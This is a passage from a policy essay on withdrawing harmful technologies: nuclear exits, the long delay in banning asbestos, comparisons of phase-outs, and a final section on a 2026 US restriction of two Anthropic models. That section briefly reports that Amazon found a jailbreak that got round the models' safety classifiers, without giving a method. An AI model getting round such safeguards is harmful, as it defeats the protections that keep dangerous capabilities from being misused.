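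The managers' own letter makes this seem less likely, because they concede in it that the present operators have no interest in running reactors again under current rules. They ask for a new nuclear law, simpler permits and incentives to invest. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on news.de, accepted that much was technically possible but argued that a four-year restart would cost more than it was worth. At Isar in Bavaria, where both reactors are being dismantled, the operator is already considering how to use the site afterwards, and ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026) mentions nuclear fusion as one possibility.

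In March 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany introduced a motion in parliament to restart nuclear power, while people who had campaigned for the exit opposed any return, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026). The same month, the physicist Harald Lesch publicly disputed remarks by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, about the exit and the prospects of small reactors (Jendrischik, *SMR*, 2026). Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that in November advisers to the think tank R21 called for nuclear power to play a larger part in Germany's electricity supply.

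Merz's government has not ordered a restart, but it is trying to stay involved in the nuclear industry. E.ON and RWE own part of Urenco, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel, but they have had no use for their stake since the exit. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the federal government now wants a stake in Urenco, apparently for military reasons as well.

### Countries that turned back and countries that did not

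Spain had planned to follow Germany by closing its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, between 2027 and 2035. Conservative parties that support nuclear power won the general election on 29 November 2026, so the plan may be abandoned. Heatmap notes that housing costs and inflation also mattered to voters, and that energy did not decide the election.

Belgium decided in 2003 to leave nuclear power by 2025. It closed five of its seven reactors between 2022 and 2025, but repealed the exit law in May 2025 and is keeping the other two running for another ten years. South Korea dropped its phase-out in 2022, before it had closed most of its fleet. A phase-out is much easier to reverse while reactors are running, because their staff, fuel contracts and permits are still in place.

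Taiwan completed its exit in May 2025, when it closed its last reactor. Three months later, most voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Italy has had no nuclear power since 1990. Its government now wants to build new reactors, which will take far longer than restarting old ones would have.

Japan, where the accident happened, stopped all its reactors by September 2013 without passing a law to end nuclear power. A new regulator wrote stricter safety rules, and operators could apply to restart any reactor that met them. The first returned in August 2015, and more than a dozen have done so since. Japan had to import a great deal of coal and gas in the meantime, and its utilities had to maintain dozens of reactors that earned nothing. The utilities permanently closed more than a third of the fleet, including all ten reactors in Fukushima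 prefecture.

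## When withdrawal fails for decades: asbestos

Asbestos kills people one at a time, usually decades after they breathe it in, whereas Germany and Japan shut reactors after accidents that people watched on television. World production of asbestos peaked about 80 years after the first official warning.

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and resist fire and most chemicals. Manufacturers have put it in pipe insulation, cement sheets, brake linings and fireproof clothing. The main types are white (chrysotile), blue (crocidolite) and brown (amosite). Inhaled fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

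### What people knew, and when

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers, and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now more careful about dust. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases.

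The same year, a French inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women at an asbestos textile factory and recommended ventilation to remove the dust. Greenberg (2008) writes that France, busy rearming after its defeat by Prussia, was no more ready to respond than Britain. Insurers reacted sooner than governments, and by 1918 some in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

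In 1930 two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published the first health survey of asbestos workers. A quarter of the 363 people they examined had asbestosis. The rate was 66 percent among those with at least 20 years in the job and zero among those with less than four years. They examined only current employees, so they missed anyone who had become too ill to work.

| Date | Evidence | Use and regulation |
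|---|---|---|
| 1898–1906 | Inspectors report lung disease and deaths | No restrictions |
| 1930–31 | Survey finds asbestosis in most long-serving workers | Britain regulates factory dust |
| 1938–43 | German authorities accept that asbestos causes lung cancer | Germany compensates workers who develop it |
| 1955 | Lung cancer at ten times the normal rate in a British factory | British rules unchanged until 1969 |
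| 1960–64 | Asbestos linked to mesothelioma | World production still rising |
| Late 1970s | – | Production peaks at nearly 5 million tonnes a year |
| 1990s | – | Bans in the Netherlands (1993), France (1997) and Britain (1999) |
| 2024 | – | The United States bans its remaining uses of white asbestos |

The epidemiologist Richard Doll produced the 1955 result after the British manufacturer Turner Brothers asked him to study deaths at its Rochdale factory. The tenfold risk applied to people exposed for 20 years or more. Turner's directors tried and failed to stop Doll from publishing the result.

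In South Africa, J. C. Wagner and colleagues traced the histories of 47 people with mesothelioma and found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Some had only played on mine waste as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. In the United States, Irving Selikoff could not get a manufacturer's records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal.

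By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Production went on growing for more than a decade.

### How the delay protected asbestos

Lung cancer tends to appear 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma about 40 years after it. This delay left a gap in the evidence that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If a factory halves its dust, researchers need at least 20 years to learn whether the new level is safe. By then the factory has probably cut the dust again, and its owner can say that past conditions made the workers sick. Murray made this argument in 1906. At a conference in 1964, researchers who had followed up Doll's workers suggested that the danger to life in the regulated parts of the factory might be gone, although few people had worked there under the improved conditions long enough for cancer to appear.

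Healthy survivors also made asbestos work look safer than it was. In the 1980s British asbestos workers pointed to the retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party as proof that the job was safe, but this left out the colleagues who had died.

The delay also made it harder to assign blame, especially once smoking became common. In later studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50. If asbestos workers who smoked had 50 times the normal risk, avoiding cigarettes would have cut it to 5 times and prevented 90 percent of their lung cancers, while avoiding asbestos would have cut it to 10 times and prevented 80 percent. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that nearly all the smokers who got lung cancer would have escaped it if they hadn't smoked.

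Politicians had little to gain from banning asbestos. In Britain, deaths from mesothelioma were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after imports did, so a minister who banned asbestos in 1965 would have seen the toll rise for the rest of his career. Even so, a study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030, or roughly 1,200 for every year of delay.

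### Testing the explanations

Manufacturers interfered with the evidence, but their secrecy explains only part of the delay before 1964 and much less of the delay after it. Besides Turner's attempt to silence Doll, a former executive of the American company Johns-Manville later described a culture of denial and secrecy there. Greenberg notes in *Hazards of unsettling the dust* that some scientists who had studied the harm, or threatened to, later became trusted advisers to the industry. But governments had enough evidence of asbestosis from their own inspectors by 1930, and Germany did not ban asbestos until 1993 even though it had accepted the link with lung cancer during the Second World War.

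The British economist Kay draws a more forgiving conclusion, that the tragedy was "a cruel trick that nature played on us" and not fundamentally anyone's fault. He worries that a search for scapegoats makes companies hide problems. His conclusion fairly describes Murray's mistake in 1906, but not the conduct of directors who had Doll's results.

The claim that people could use asbestos safely prolonged its use, because it let governments regulate asbestos instead of banning it. Britain's 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. The rules did not protect insulation fitters and builders, who often breathed more dust than factory workers. Britain's 1969 rules set a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre of air. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers exposed at that level would develop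 asbestosis. Such controls might work in a few well-run factories, but they were unlikely to protect everyone who sawed asbestos cement sheets.

Asbestos was also cheap, but only because its buyers did not pay for the illness. Gee and Greenberg put the future cost of asbestos cancers in the European Union at €400 billion, by valuing 400,000 deaths at €1 million each. At the lower end of the forecasts, 250,000 deaths, the cost would be €250 billion. EU imports stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year for much of the 1970s. If they had run at that rate for 30 years, the total would be 24 million tonnes, which gives

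€250–400 billion / 24 million ≈ €10,000–17,000 a tonne

in deaths alone, far more than buyers paid for the fibre. The true figure is probably higher, since imports were lower for most of those years and many people had already died.

Most uses of asbestos had a substitute by the 1970s. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, although the *Lancet* still called asbestos "often irreplaceable" in 1967. The number of uses slowed withdrawal, because each product needed its own replacement. France dealt with this in 1997 by banning all asbestos and allowing temporary exemptions, reviewed every year, where no safer material worked. The CFC treaty handled asthma inhalers in much the same way.

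Mining regions explain Canada's defence of asbestos better than they explain Britain's delay in banning it. Canada challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Canada and Quebec filed arguments against the American ban. Canadian trade unions joined the American case on the side of the mines. Canada banned asbestos in 2018, after its last mines had closed. Britain had no asbestos mines to protect, but it did not ban asbestos until 1999.

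The final explanation is that most of the victims were manual workers and their families, whose illness cost manufacturers very little. Turner's profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, while its payments to some widows, at £1 a week, had barely changed since the 1930s. Together with the long latency, this explains more of the delay than the other factors do, because a company could earn its profits decades before anyone could make it pay for the damage.

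### How the American ban fell

The EPA started work on asbestos in 1979 and reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to ban nearly all asbestos products in three stages. The ban would take effect in 1990 for flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses, in 1993 for most brakes, and in 1996 for the rest, including cement pipe, shingles and replacement brakes. Companies could ask for a waiver if no substitute appeared in time.

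Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but it found that the agency had not adequately justified so broad a ban. The later ruling against the drilling moratorium rested on a similar objection.

The act required the EPA to control an "unreasonable risk" by the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. Its options ranged from a total ban, through limits on quantity, to warning labels and rules on use. The judges ruled that the EPA had to start with the least burdensome option, work out the costs and benefits of each, and move to a stricter one only after showing that the milder ones were inadequate. The EPA had compared only a total ban and no further regulation. It argued that no level of exposure was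 free of risk, but the judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

The EPA had also declined to weigh the dangers of substitutes. Brakes accounted for almost three-quarters of the deaths it hoped to prevent, but engineers it had commissioned warned that non-asbestos replacements might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos. Plastic pipe, the most likely replacement for asbestos-cement pipe, was made with a chemical that causes cancer. The court expected the EPA to respond once someone produced credible evidence that an alternative could kill people, though it did not expect the agency to test every alternative.

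Then there was the cost. The judges picked out several products for which the ban looked extravagant:

| Product | Lives saved, by the EPA's estimate | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
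| Whole ban | 148–202 | $450–800 million | $2–5 million |

The last cost per life, derived from the EPA's totals, is far lower than the others because the brake ban was comparatively cheap. A narrower rule would have been easier to defend, since the judges said they might have upheld the ban on brakes for new cars if the EPA had first considered milder measures.

The slowness of the disease hurt the EPA's case as well. The agency had quantified benefits only up to 2000 and called the rest "unquantified". The judges rejected so short a period, and a longer one would have helped the EPA. But they also wanted it to discount each death from the date of the injury instead of the date of exposure. Discounting gives future benefits less weight. At 3 percent a year, a death 40 years away counts as

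1 / 1.03⁴⁰ ≈ 0.31

of a death today, so preventing a mesothelioma would be worth less than a third as much as preventing a fatal fall.

Finally, the EPA had introduced a new way of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, so opponents had no chance to challenge it. The new method raised the projected number of lives saved by more than a third.

Some of these criticisms were fair. The EPA had spent ten years on the rule and could have calculated what stricter workplace limits would achieve. But the burden of proof was heavy for such a slow harm, since nobody could observe the results of a milder rule for 20 to 40 years. The FAA needed only signs that the crashes might share a cause to ground the 737 MAX, while the EPA lost despite knowing the cause of the harm, because it had not ruled out enough alternatives.

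The surviving part of the ban covered new uses of asbestos and products that nobody was making in July 1989. Rothschild (2024) recounts that lawyers came to see the act as a dead letter, and that after the ruling the EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals.

### A new law and a second ban

In 2016, Congress amended the act to remove the "least burdensome" test and require the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency still considers cost when it decides how to address the risk. The first rule under the new process, the EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), bans the remaining American uses of white asbestos.

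Few uses of asbestos were left. The main one was in chlorine plants, which use asbestos diaphragms to keep chlorine apart from the caustic soda made alongside it. According to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Ban on Ongoing Uses of Asbestos*, asbestos imports for these plants had to stop at once. The ban applied to replacement brakes six months after the rule took effect, to most sheet gaskets after two years, and to gaskets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, after five years.

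In 2025 the EPA decided to reconsider the rule, a process that the National Law Review reported could take 30 months, but it dropped the plan in July. Chemical companies had already sued to weaken the rule, while the United Steelworkers and public health groups had sued to strengthen it. The cases went to the same court that threw out the 1989 ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups suing, a government lawyer argued at the June 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

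The Fifth Circuit's judges never answered her, because in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, they dismissed every challenge for lack of standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete injury. The industry associations had not shown which companies belonged to them. Olin, a chlorine maker that was plainly affected, had withdrawn in May. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reports that Olin wanted to concentrate on asking the EPA for two more years.

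The union described thousands of workers who handle gaskets but did not name any of them. Gelman (2026) explains in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that firefighters offered data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court called their claim of increased risk conjecture. People exposed to a slow poison may therefore be unable to challenge a weak rule until they are ill, when a stronger rule can no longer help them.

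So the ban is in force at the end of 2026, but no court has ruled on whether the EPA justified it. The lack of a ruling matters for other chemicals. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September the same court struck down both the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, and its finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk.

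### What moved the countries that banned it

In Britain, journalists and victims had more effect on regulation than new science did. Television programmes in 1971 and 1975 exposed conditions at an asbestos factory in Yorkshire, and a local MP's complaint led to a critical report on the factory inspectors. In 1979 a government committee recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. In 1982 Yorkshire Television showed *Alice, a Fight for Life*, about a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after a few months' work at the same factory. Doll criticised it as emotional and unscientific, but the government soon tightened the dust limits and began licensing contractors who remove asbestos.

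Lawsuits made asbestos expensive for its manufacturers. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, to deal with the claims against it, and in 1994 Turner arranged to pay up to £1 billion. EU imports fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. When Britain and France banned asbestos completely, most manufacturers there had already given it up, so the bans met less resistance than they would have in 1965.

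France then had to defend its ban at the WTO, where Canada argued that controlled use was a reasonable alternative. The WTO's appeal judges rejected this argument in 2001 because nobody had shown that such controls worked. They also ruled that a country need not quantify the risk, or follow the majority of scientists, to protect health. The American judges had faced much the same argument ten years earlier and made the EPA disprove it. The WTO was deciding what a country may do, while the American court was deciding what a statute required of an agency. Even so, who had to prove whether "safe use" worked largely decided each case.

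### Where asbestos is still in use

More than 50 countries have banned asbestos, according to ASSP's *EPA Bans Ongoing Uses of Asbestos*. But the world still mined more than a million tonnes a year in the early 2020s, about half of it in Russia and most of the rest in Kazakhstan, China and Brazil. India is the largest importer, mainly for cement roofing. Brazil's supreme court banned asbestos in 2017, but a mine there has continued to export it. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure to asbestos, most of which happened decades ago, so the effects of today's sales will not show until the middle of the century.

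Governments have not even agreed to require a warning before exports of white asbestos, practically the only type still sold. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires exporters of a listed substance to get the importing country's informed consent first. The treaty lists blue and brown asbestos, and its scientific committee has recommended adding white. But listing needs consensus, which gives each exporting country a veto, and a few countries have blocked the addition at one meeting after another since 2006, most recently in 2025. Canada was among them until 2012, and Russia and Kazakhstan have led the opposition since. The ozone treaty, by contrast, used trade restrictions to draw countries in.

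### Removing it or leaving it in place

Countries that banned asbestos still have it in walls, ceilings and pipes. As a student and trainee, a British surgeon used tunnels under a London hospital where the pipe insulation was damaged. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and his family received £1.15 million in 2000.

Sound asbestos board releases few fibres if nobody disturbs it, and careless removal can put more into the air than leaving it alone. Owners therefore often seal it, label it, inspect it regularly and warn anyone who comes to drill or rewire. Waiting is also cheaper. Suppose an invented school will be demolished in 30 years, removal costs $1 million now or then, and inspections cost $10,000 a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, waiting costs

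$412,000 + $196,000 = $608,000

in today's money, so it saves about $390,000. The workers at demolition will also have an empty building to themselves. Against this, the owner has to set 30 years of possible accidents. Crumbling pipe insulation in a busy corridor should come out now, while an intact panel behind a locked door can probably stay.

The main weakness of leaving asbestos in place is that every later owner has to keep a record of it and every electrician has to see that record. In 2022 a committee of British MPs proposed a 40-year deadline for clearing asbestos from non-domestic buildings, but the government rejected the proposal. Poland aims to remove all of its asbestos by 2032.

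The American ban of 2024 does not cover asbestos already in old buildings. A court ruled in 2019 that the EPA could not ignore this asbestos (EPA, 2021), and the agency has since found that it poses an unreasonable risk when people disturb it, but has not yet issued rules. Demolition can also spread the material. Australia banned asbestos at the end of 2003. Twenty years later, *From a 'magic mineral' to the stuff of nightmares* (Klebe, 2024) reported asbestos-contaminated garden mulch in a scare that covered hundreds of sites in New South Wales, including schools and hospitals.

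## What made withdrawal possible across the cases

Every 737 MAX was grounded within eight days of the model's second crash, but most countries took most of a century to act on asbestos. Seven conditions might explain differences like this.

| Condition | 737 MAX | Vioxx | CFCs | Takata airbags | German nuclear power | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible and quickly attributed | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Abroad only | No |
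| Few points of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the factory | No | Yes | No |
| Substitute available | Yes | Yes | For some uses | Late | Yes, but often coal | For most uses |
| Safe state | Yes | Yes | No | Parked cars only | Partly; waste remains | If undisturbed |
| Losers compensated or weak | Airlines only | No | Yes | Partly | Compensated late | No |
| Foreign regulators moved first | Yes | No | On aerosols | No | No | Yes |
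| A firm gained and helped | No | No | Yes | Rival suppliers | Wind companies | No |
| **Exit completed** | Yes, until repaired | Yes | Nearly | No | Yes | No |

Having few points of control is the only condition without an exception among these cases. For each of the other conditions, at least one withdrawal succeeded without it, or failed or stalled despite it.

### Exceptions among the cases

Obvious harm was neither necessary for withdrawal nor enough to complete it. Two similar crashes within five months made people suspect the MAX immediately. But Merck withdrew Vioxx although no doctor could tell which heart attacks it had caused, and Germany closed its reactors after an accident that revealed no new danger in its own plants. Takata's airbags visibly injured people, and the recall is still unfinished.

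Visible harm probably shortens the delay. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review, found that the first reports of side effects came a median of 5.5 years after launch for drugs that damaged the heart, and 15 years for drugs that people abused. The review covers only drugs that left the market, so it leaves out any whose harm nobody noticed.

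Asbestos had substitutes for most of its uses by the 1970s, decades before most bans. But governments agreed to halve CFC use before refrigerator makers had a replacement ready. Substitutes can also undo some of the benefit of withdrawing a technology. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *From terminating to transforming*, point out that pesticide production and use grew significantly after governments banned DDT, and that Britain's electricity system still relied heavily on natural gas after it gave up most of its coal.

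CFCs had no safe state, because those already in use kept leaking. Merck kept selling Vioxx for four years after the VIGOR trial, even though the drug did have a safe state.

Boeing lost more than $20 billion and could not prevent the grounding of the 737 MAX. Germany compensated its utilities, but they did not settle until ten years after parliament voted to exit nuclear power, so the money cannot have bought their consent. Britain was slow to ban asbestos even though it had no mining industry to oppose a ban.

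Jewell (2017) puts more weight on who stood to win and lose. By the early 2000s, Germany's nuclear industry had gone 15 years without a new domestic order. Wind power supplied less than a tenth as much electricity as nuclear but employed more people. Germany also had about 70,000 coal-mining jobs, compared with about 1,000 in Japan. Japan's electricity demand had grown quickly, and its nuclear industry was expanding. Jewell argues that these differences, which date from the 1990s, explain why Germany legislated an exit in 2002 while Japan planned more reactors. A comparison of two countries cannot show which difference mattered most, but it is a good reason not to treat the German exit as just a reaction to Fukushima.

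Foreign regulators had a strong effect on the Boeing 737 MAX, which 51 of them had grounded before the FAA did, but much less on leaded petrol. Newman, in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023), recounts that in 1986 Japan became the first country to phase it out completely, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling it for road use. Foreign airlines lose routes when a country closes its airspace to their aircraft, whereas a country that phases out leaded petrol does not affect filling stations abroad.

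DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. No company played a similar part in withdrawing Vioxx or grounding the MAX. Takata's rivals gained orders for replacement inflators, but that did not get owners who ignored their recall letters to have the inflators replaced.

### What six cases can show

Only one of the seven conditions, the number of points of control, matches the result in all six cases. The four completed exits had few, and the two unfinished ones had many. This makes sense because an authority can give orders to 59 airlines or four utilities and check that they obey, but it cannot do that with millions of car owners or everyone who saws cement sheets.

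The match is less impressive than it looks. Suppose each condition held in four of the six cases at random. A given condition would match the four completed exits with a probability of 1 in 15, and the chance that at least one of seven would match is

1 − (14/15)⁷ ≈ 38 percent

The number of control points also depends on whether a policy targets production or use. Few factories made CFCs, but hundreds of millions of household refrigerators contained them. Asbestos production has few control points because four countries now mine nearly all of it, but those countries do not want to stop. Having few control points helps only if the people who hold them are willing to act or someone else can make them.

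The conditions also overlap. The MAX fully met five of the seven, so we can't tell from its grounding which of them mattered. Anyone judging whether a substitute was "available" already knows how the case ended, which makes it tempting to find one wherever the withdrawal worked. Kerr and Winskel (2022), in *Have we been here before*, warn that people who reason from past phase-outs tend to use partial and anecdotal evidence, and that this can mislead.

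The cases suggest that some conditions make a withdrawal easier to order, while others help the order take effect quickly. Visible harm and foreign pressure made it easier to ground the MAX. The order took effect at once because few airlines flew the plane and it was safe when parked. NHTSA also had the authority to order repairs of Takata's airbags, but it then had to wait for replacement parts and for owners to bring in their cars.

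### What larger comparisons found

Researchers have written a great deal about phase-outs but have not settled which conditions matter. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom, writing for Koretsky and Stegmaier's book, searched an academic database for publications that mentioned a phase-out together with a policy and an environmental problem. They found 1,097, removed the irrelevant ones, and classified the remaining 868, published between 1976 and 2021.

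The reviewers found that international agreements made up 53 percent of the policy instruments mentioned in work on the ozone layer. In work on human health, domestic rules such as bans and standards were the largest group, at 46 percent. But the reviewers coded only titles, abstracts and keywords. They counted how often publications mentioned a policy and did not assess whether it worked. They concluded that the field still lacks a widely accepted theory of phase-outs, and called for systematic comparisons of the conditions that allow governments to adopt them.

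*Decline by design* (Trencher, Duygan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what works. The study collected 233 policies that ten high-emitting industrial countries use to reduce carbon-intensive activities, such as burning coal for electricity. It scored each policy on up to seven features, including whether it was mandatory, how fast it worked and how much of the activity it covered. On average, a high-scoring policy was associated with a projected cut of 3.8 percent in its sector's emissions, compared with 1.1 percent for a low-scoring one. After accounting for these features, the study found no clear difference between policies that restricted the old technology directly and those that promoted a replacement.

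Only 95 of the policies had estimates of their effect, all of them forecasts by the governments responsible. Forecasts will naturally show a larger effect for a mandatory rule covering a whole sector than for a voluntary one covering part of it. They do not show which policies will survive a lawsuit or a change of government, and some, like Germany's first nuclear exit law, do not survive.

Fukushima offers a better comparison in one respect, because many countries faced the same event. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) reports that some of them sped up a nuclear exit while others kept expanding, and that electricity markets and financing problems also shaped their decisions. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* examined 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a disaster is more likely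 to change policy when protest is intense, matches public opinion and has the backing of major political allies, as in Germany.

### How much difference protest made

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated the influence of past protests to judge whether campaigns against AI might succeed. The estimates are 10 to 30 percent for Germany's nuclear exit, 5 to 25 percent for the first national bans on CFCs in the late 1970s, and 1 to 10 percent for the stricter international rules from 1990. Some other estimates are higher, such as 30 to 50 percent for Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s.

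Each figure is the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. A difference of 20 percentage points could mean that protests raised the chance of Germany's exit from 5 to 25 percent, making it five times as likely, or from 80 to 100 percent, in which case it would probably have happened without them.

Harrison first calculated the figures by subtracting the probability without protests from 100 percent, as if protests had made the outcome certain. If the real chances were 60 percent with protests and 40 percent without, that method would give 60 percentage points instead of 20. Harrison edited the article after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed this out.

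The numbers are personal judgements based on two to five hours of research per case. Harrison warns that important historical factors may be missing, and discloses taking part in AI protests. Protest also seemed likely to have mattered in each of these cases, so they provide little evidence of how often protests fail.

For Germany, the estimated effect of protest depends on which protests are counted. Without the marches of March 2011, the country would still have had the Green party, the 2002 exit law and decades of public opposition, but it would probably have had none of these without the whole movement since the 1970s. The effect of the marches alone may be near the bottom of Harrison's range, especially if Jewell is right that the nuclear industry was weak, while the effect of the whole movement could be well above the top.

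In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tried to avoid studying only famous successes. Most earlier comparisons of anti-nuclear movements covered four countries or fewer, and nearly all included France, Germany, Sweden or the United States. Kolb compared 18 countries in the period before the Chernobyl accident, including some with less conflict over nuclear power, such as Ireland and Norway. The movements' influence depended on public opinion, divisions among political leaders, the country's institutions and how achievable their goals were. This is stronger evidence than Harrison's estimates, though 18 countries are still few for separating the effects of four causes.

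### Refusing a technology and giving one up

Much of the evidence that societies can resist tempting technologies comes from technologies they never came to rely on. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. One is geoengineering, especially spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, but climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even research into it. Another is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first began only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

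The third case is nuclear power, which many countries restricted or never adopted. Until about 1970, reactors were getting cheaper to build as companies gained experience. Public opposition and stricter rules then led companies to build fewer reactors and learn less, so reactors stayed expensive and became easier to reject.

AI Impacts credits social norms with making restraint possible, especially when enforceable rules support them. It also notes that regulators, like officials who decide whether to release grounded aircraft, are blamed more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, so refusal is safer for them. The main doubt about these cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. For example, vaccinating people a month earlier would have been worth a great deal to society, but a drug company might have captured little of that value.

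Maas surveys a longer list of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust", and Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network. Some of these decisions came from fear of the risks, and others from cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubts that the technology would work.

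Maas's survey suggests that historians may undercount restraint because unbuilt weapons leave less of a record than weapons that were used. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. But some projects were poor prospects, and dropping them took little restraint. Maas concludes that the history offers no blueprint for a reliable policy.

Two features that made restraint easier were a long development period without profitable uses and a single institution in charge. An entrenched technology no longer has the first, because people already profit from it. Regulators can also expect more blame for removing a popular product than for keeping a new one off the market, because people who depended on the popular product will notice its loss.

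Kolb drew the same distinction for nuclear power. Movements in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway only had to stop their governments from starting a programme, whereas those in most other countries faced reactors that had been running for years. Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Although the money was already spent, stopping was still easier than in countries with running reactors because nobody yet relied on the plant for electricity.

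## How AI systems have been withdrawn so far

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the American company Anthropic released them. Anthropic took both offline worldwide on the evening of the restriction and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. The government acted almost as early as Austrian voters did when they stopped a nuclear power station before anyone relied on it.

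### From a warning to a shutdown in a day

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

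On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the government that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat, but Anthropic left them running.

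In a formal order that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models anywhere or give any foreign national access to them. He feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

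Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone. The order took effect at once, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including those employed by Anthropic.

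Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded the withdrawal of Fable 5 in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, using a script that sent the model a greeting about every minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m. but was unavailable at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. By comparison, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. Fable 5 was a hosted product that ran on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Customers reached it over the internet, so one company could withdraw it without contacting any users.

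### What users did without it

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the error message in Willison's log directed users to one of them, Opus 4.8. The Next Web reported that developers went back to the older Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a significant downgrade for heavy programming work. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was not generally available either, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit its release.

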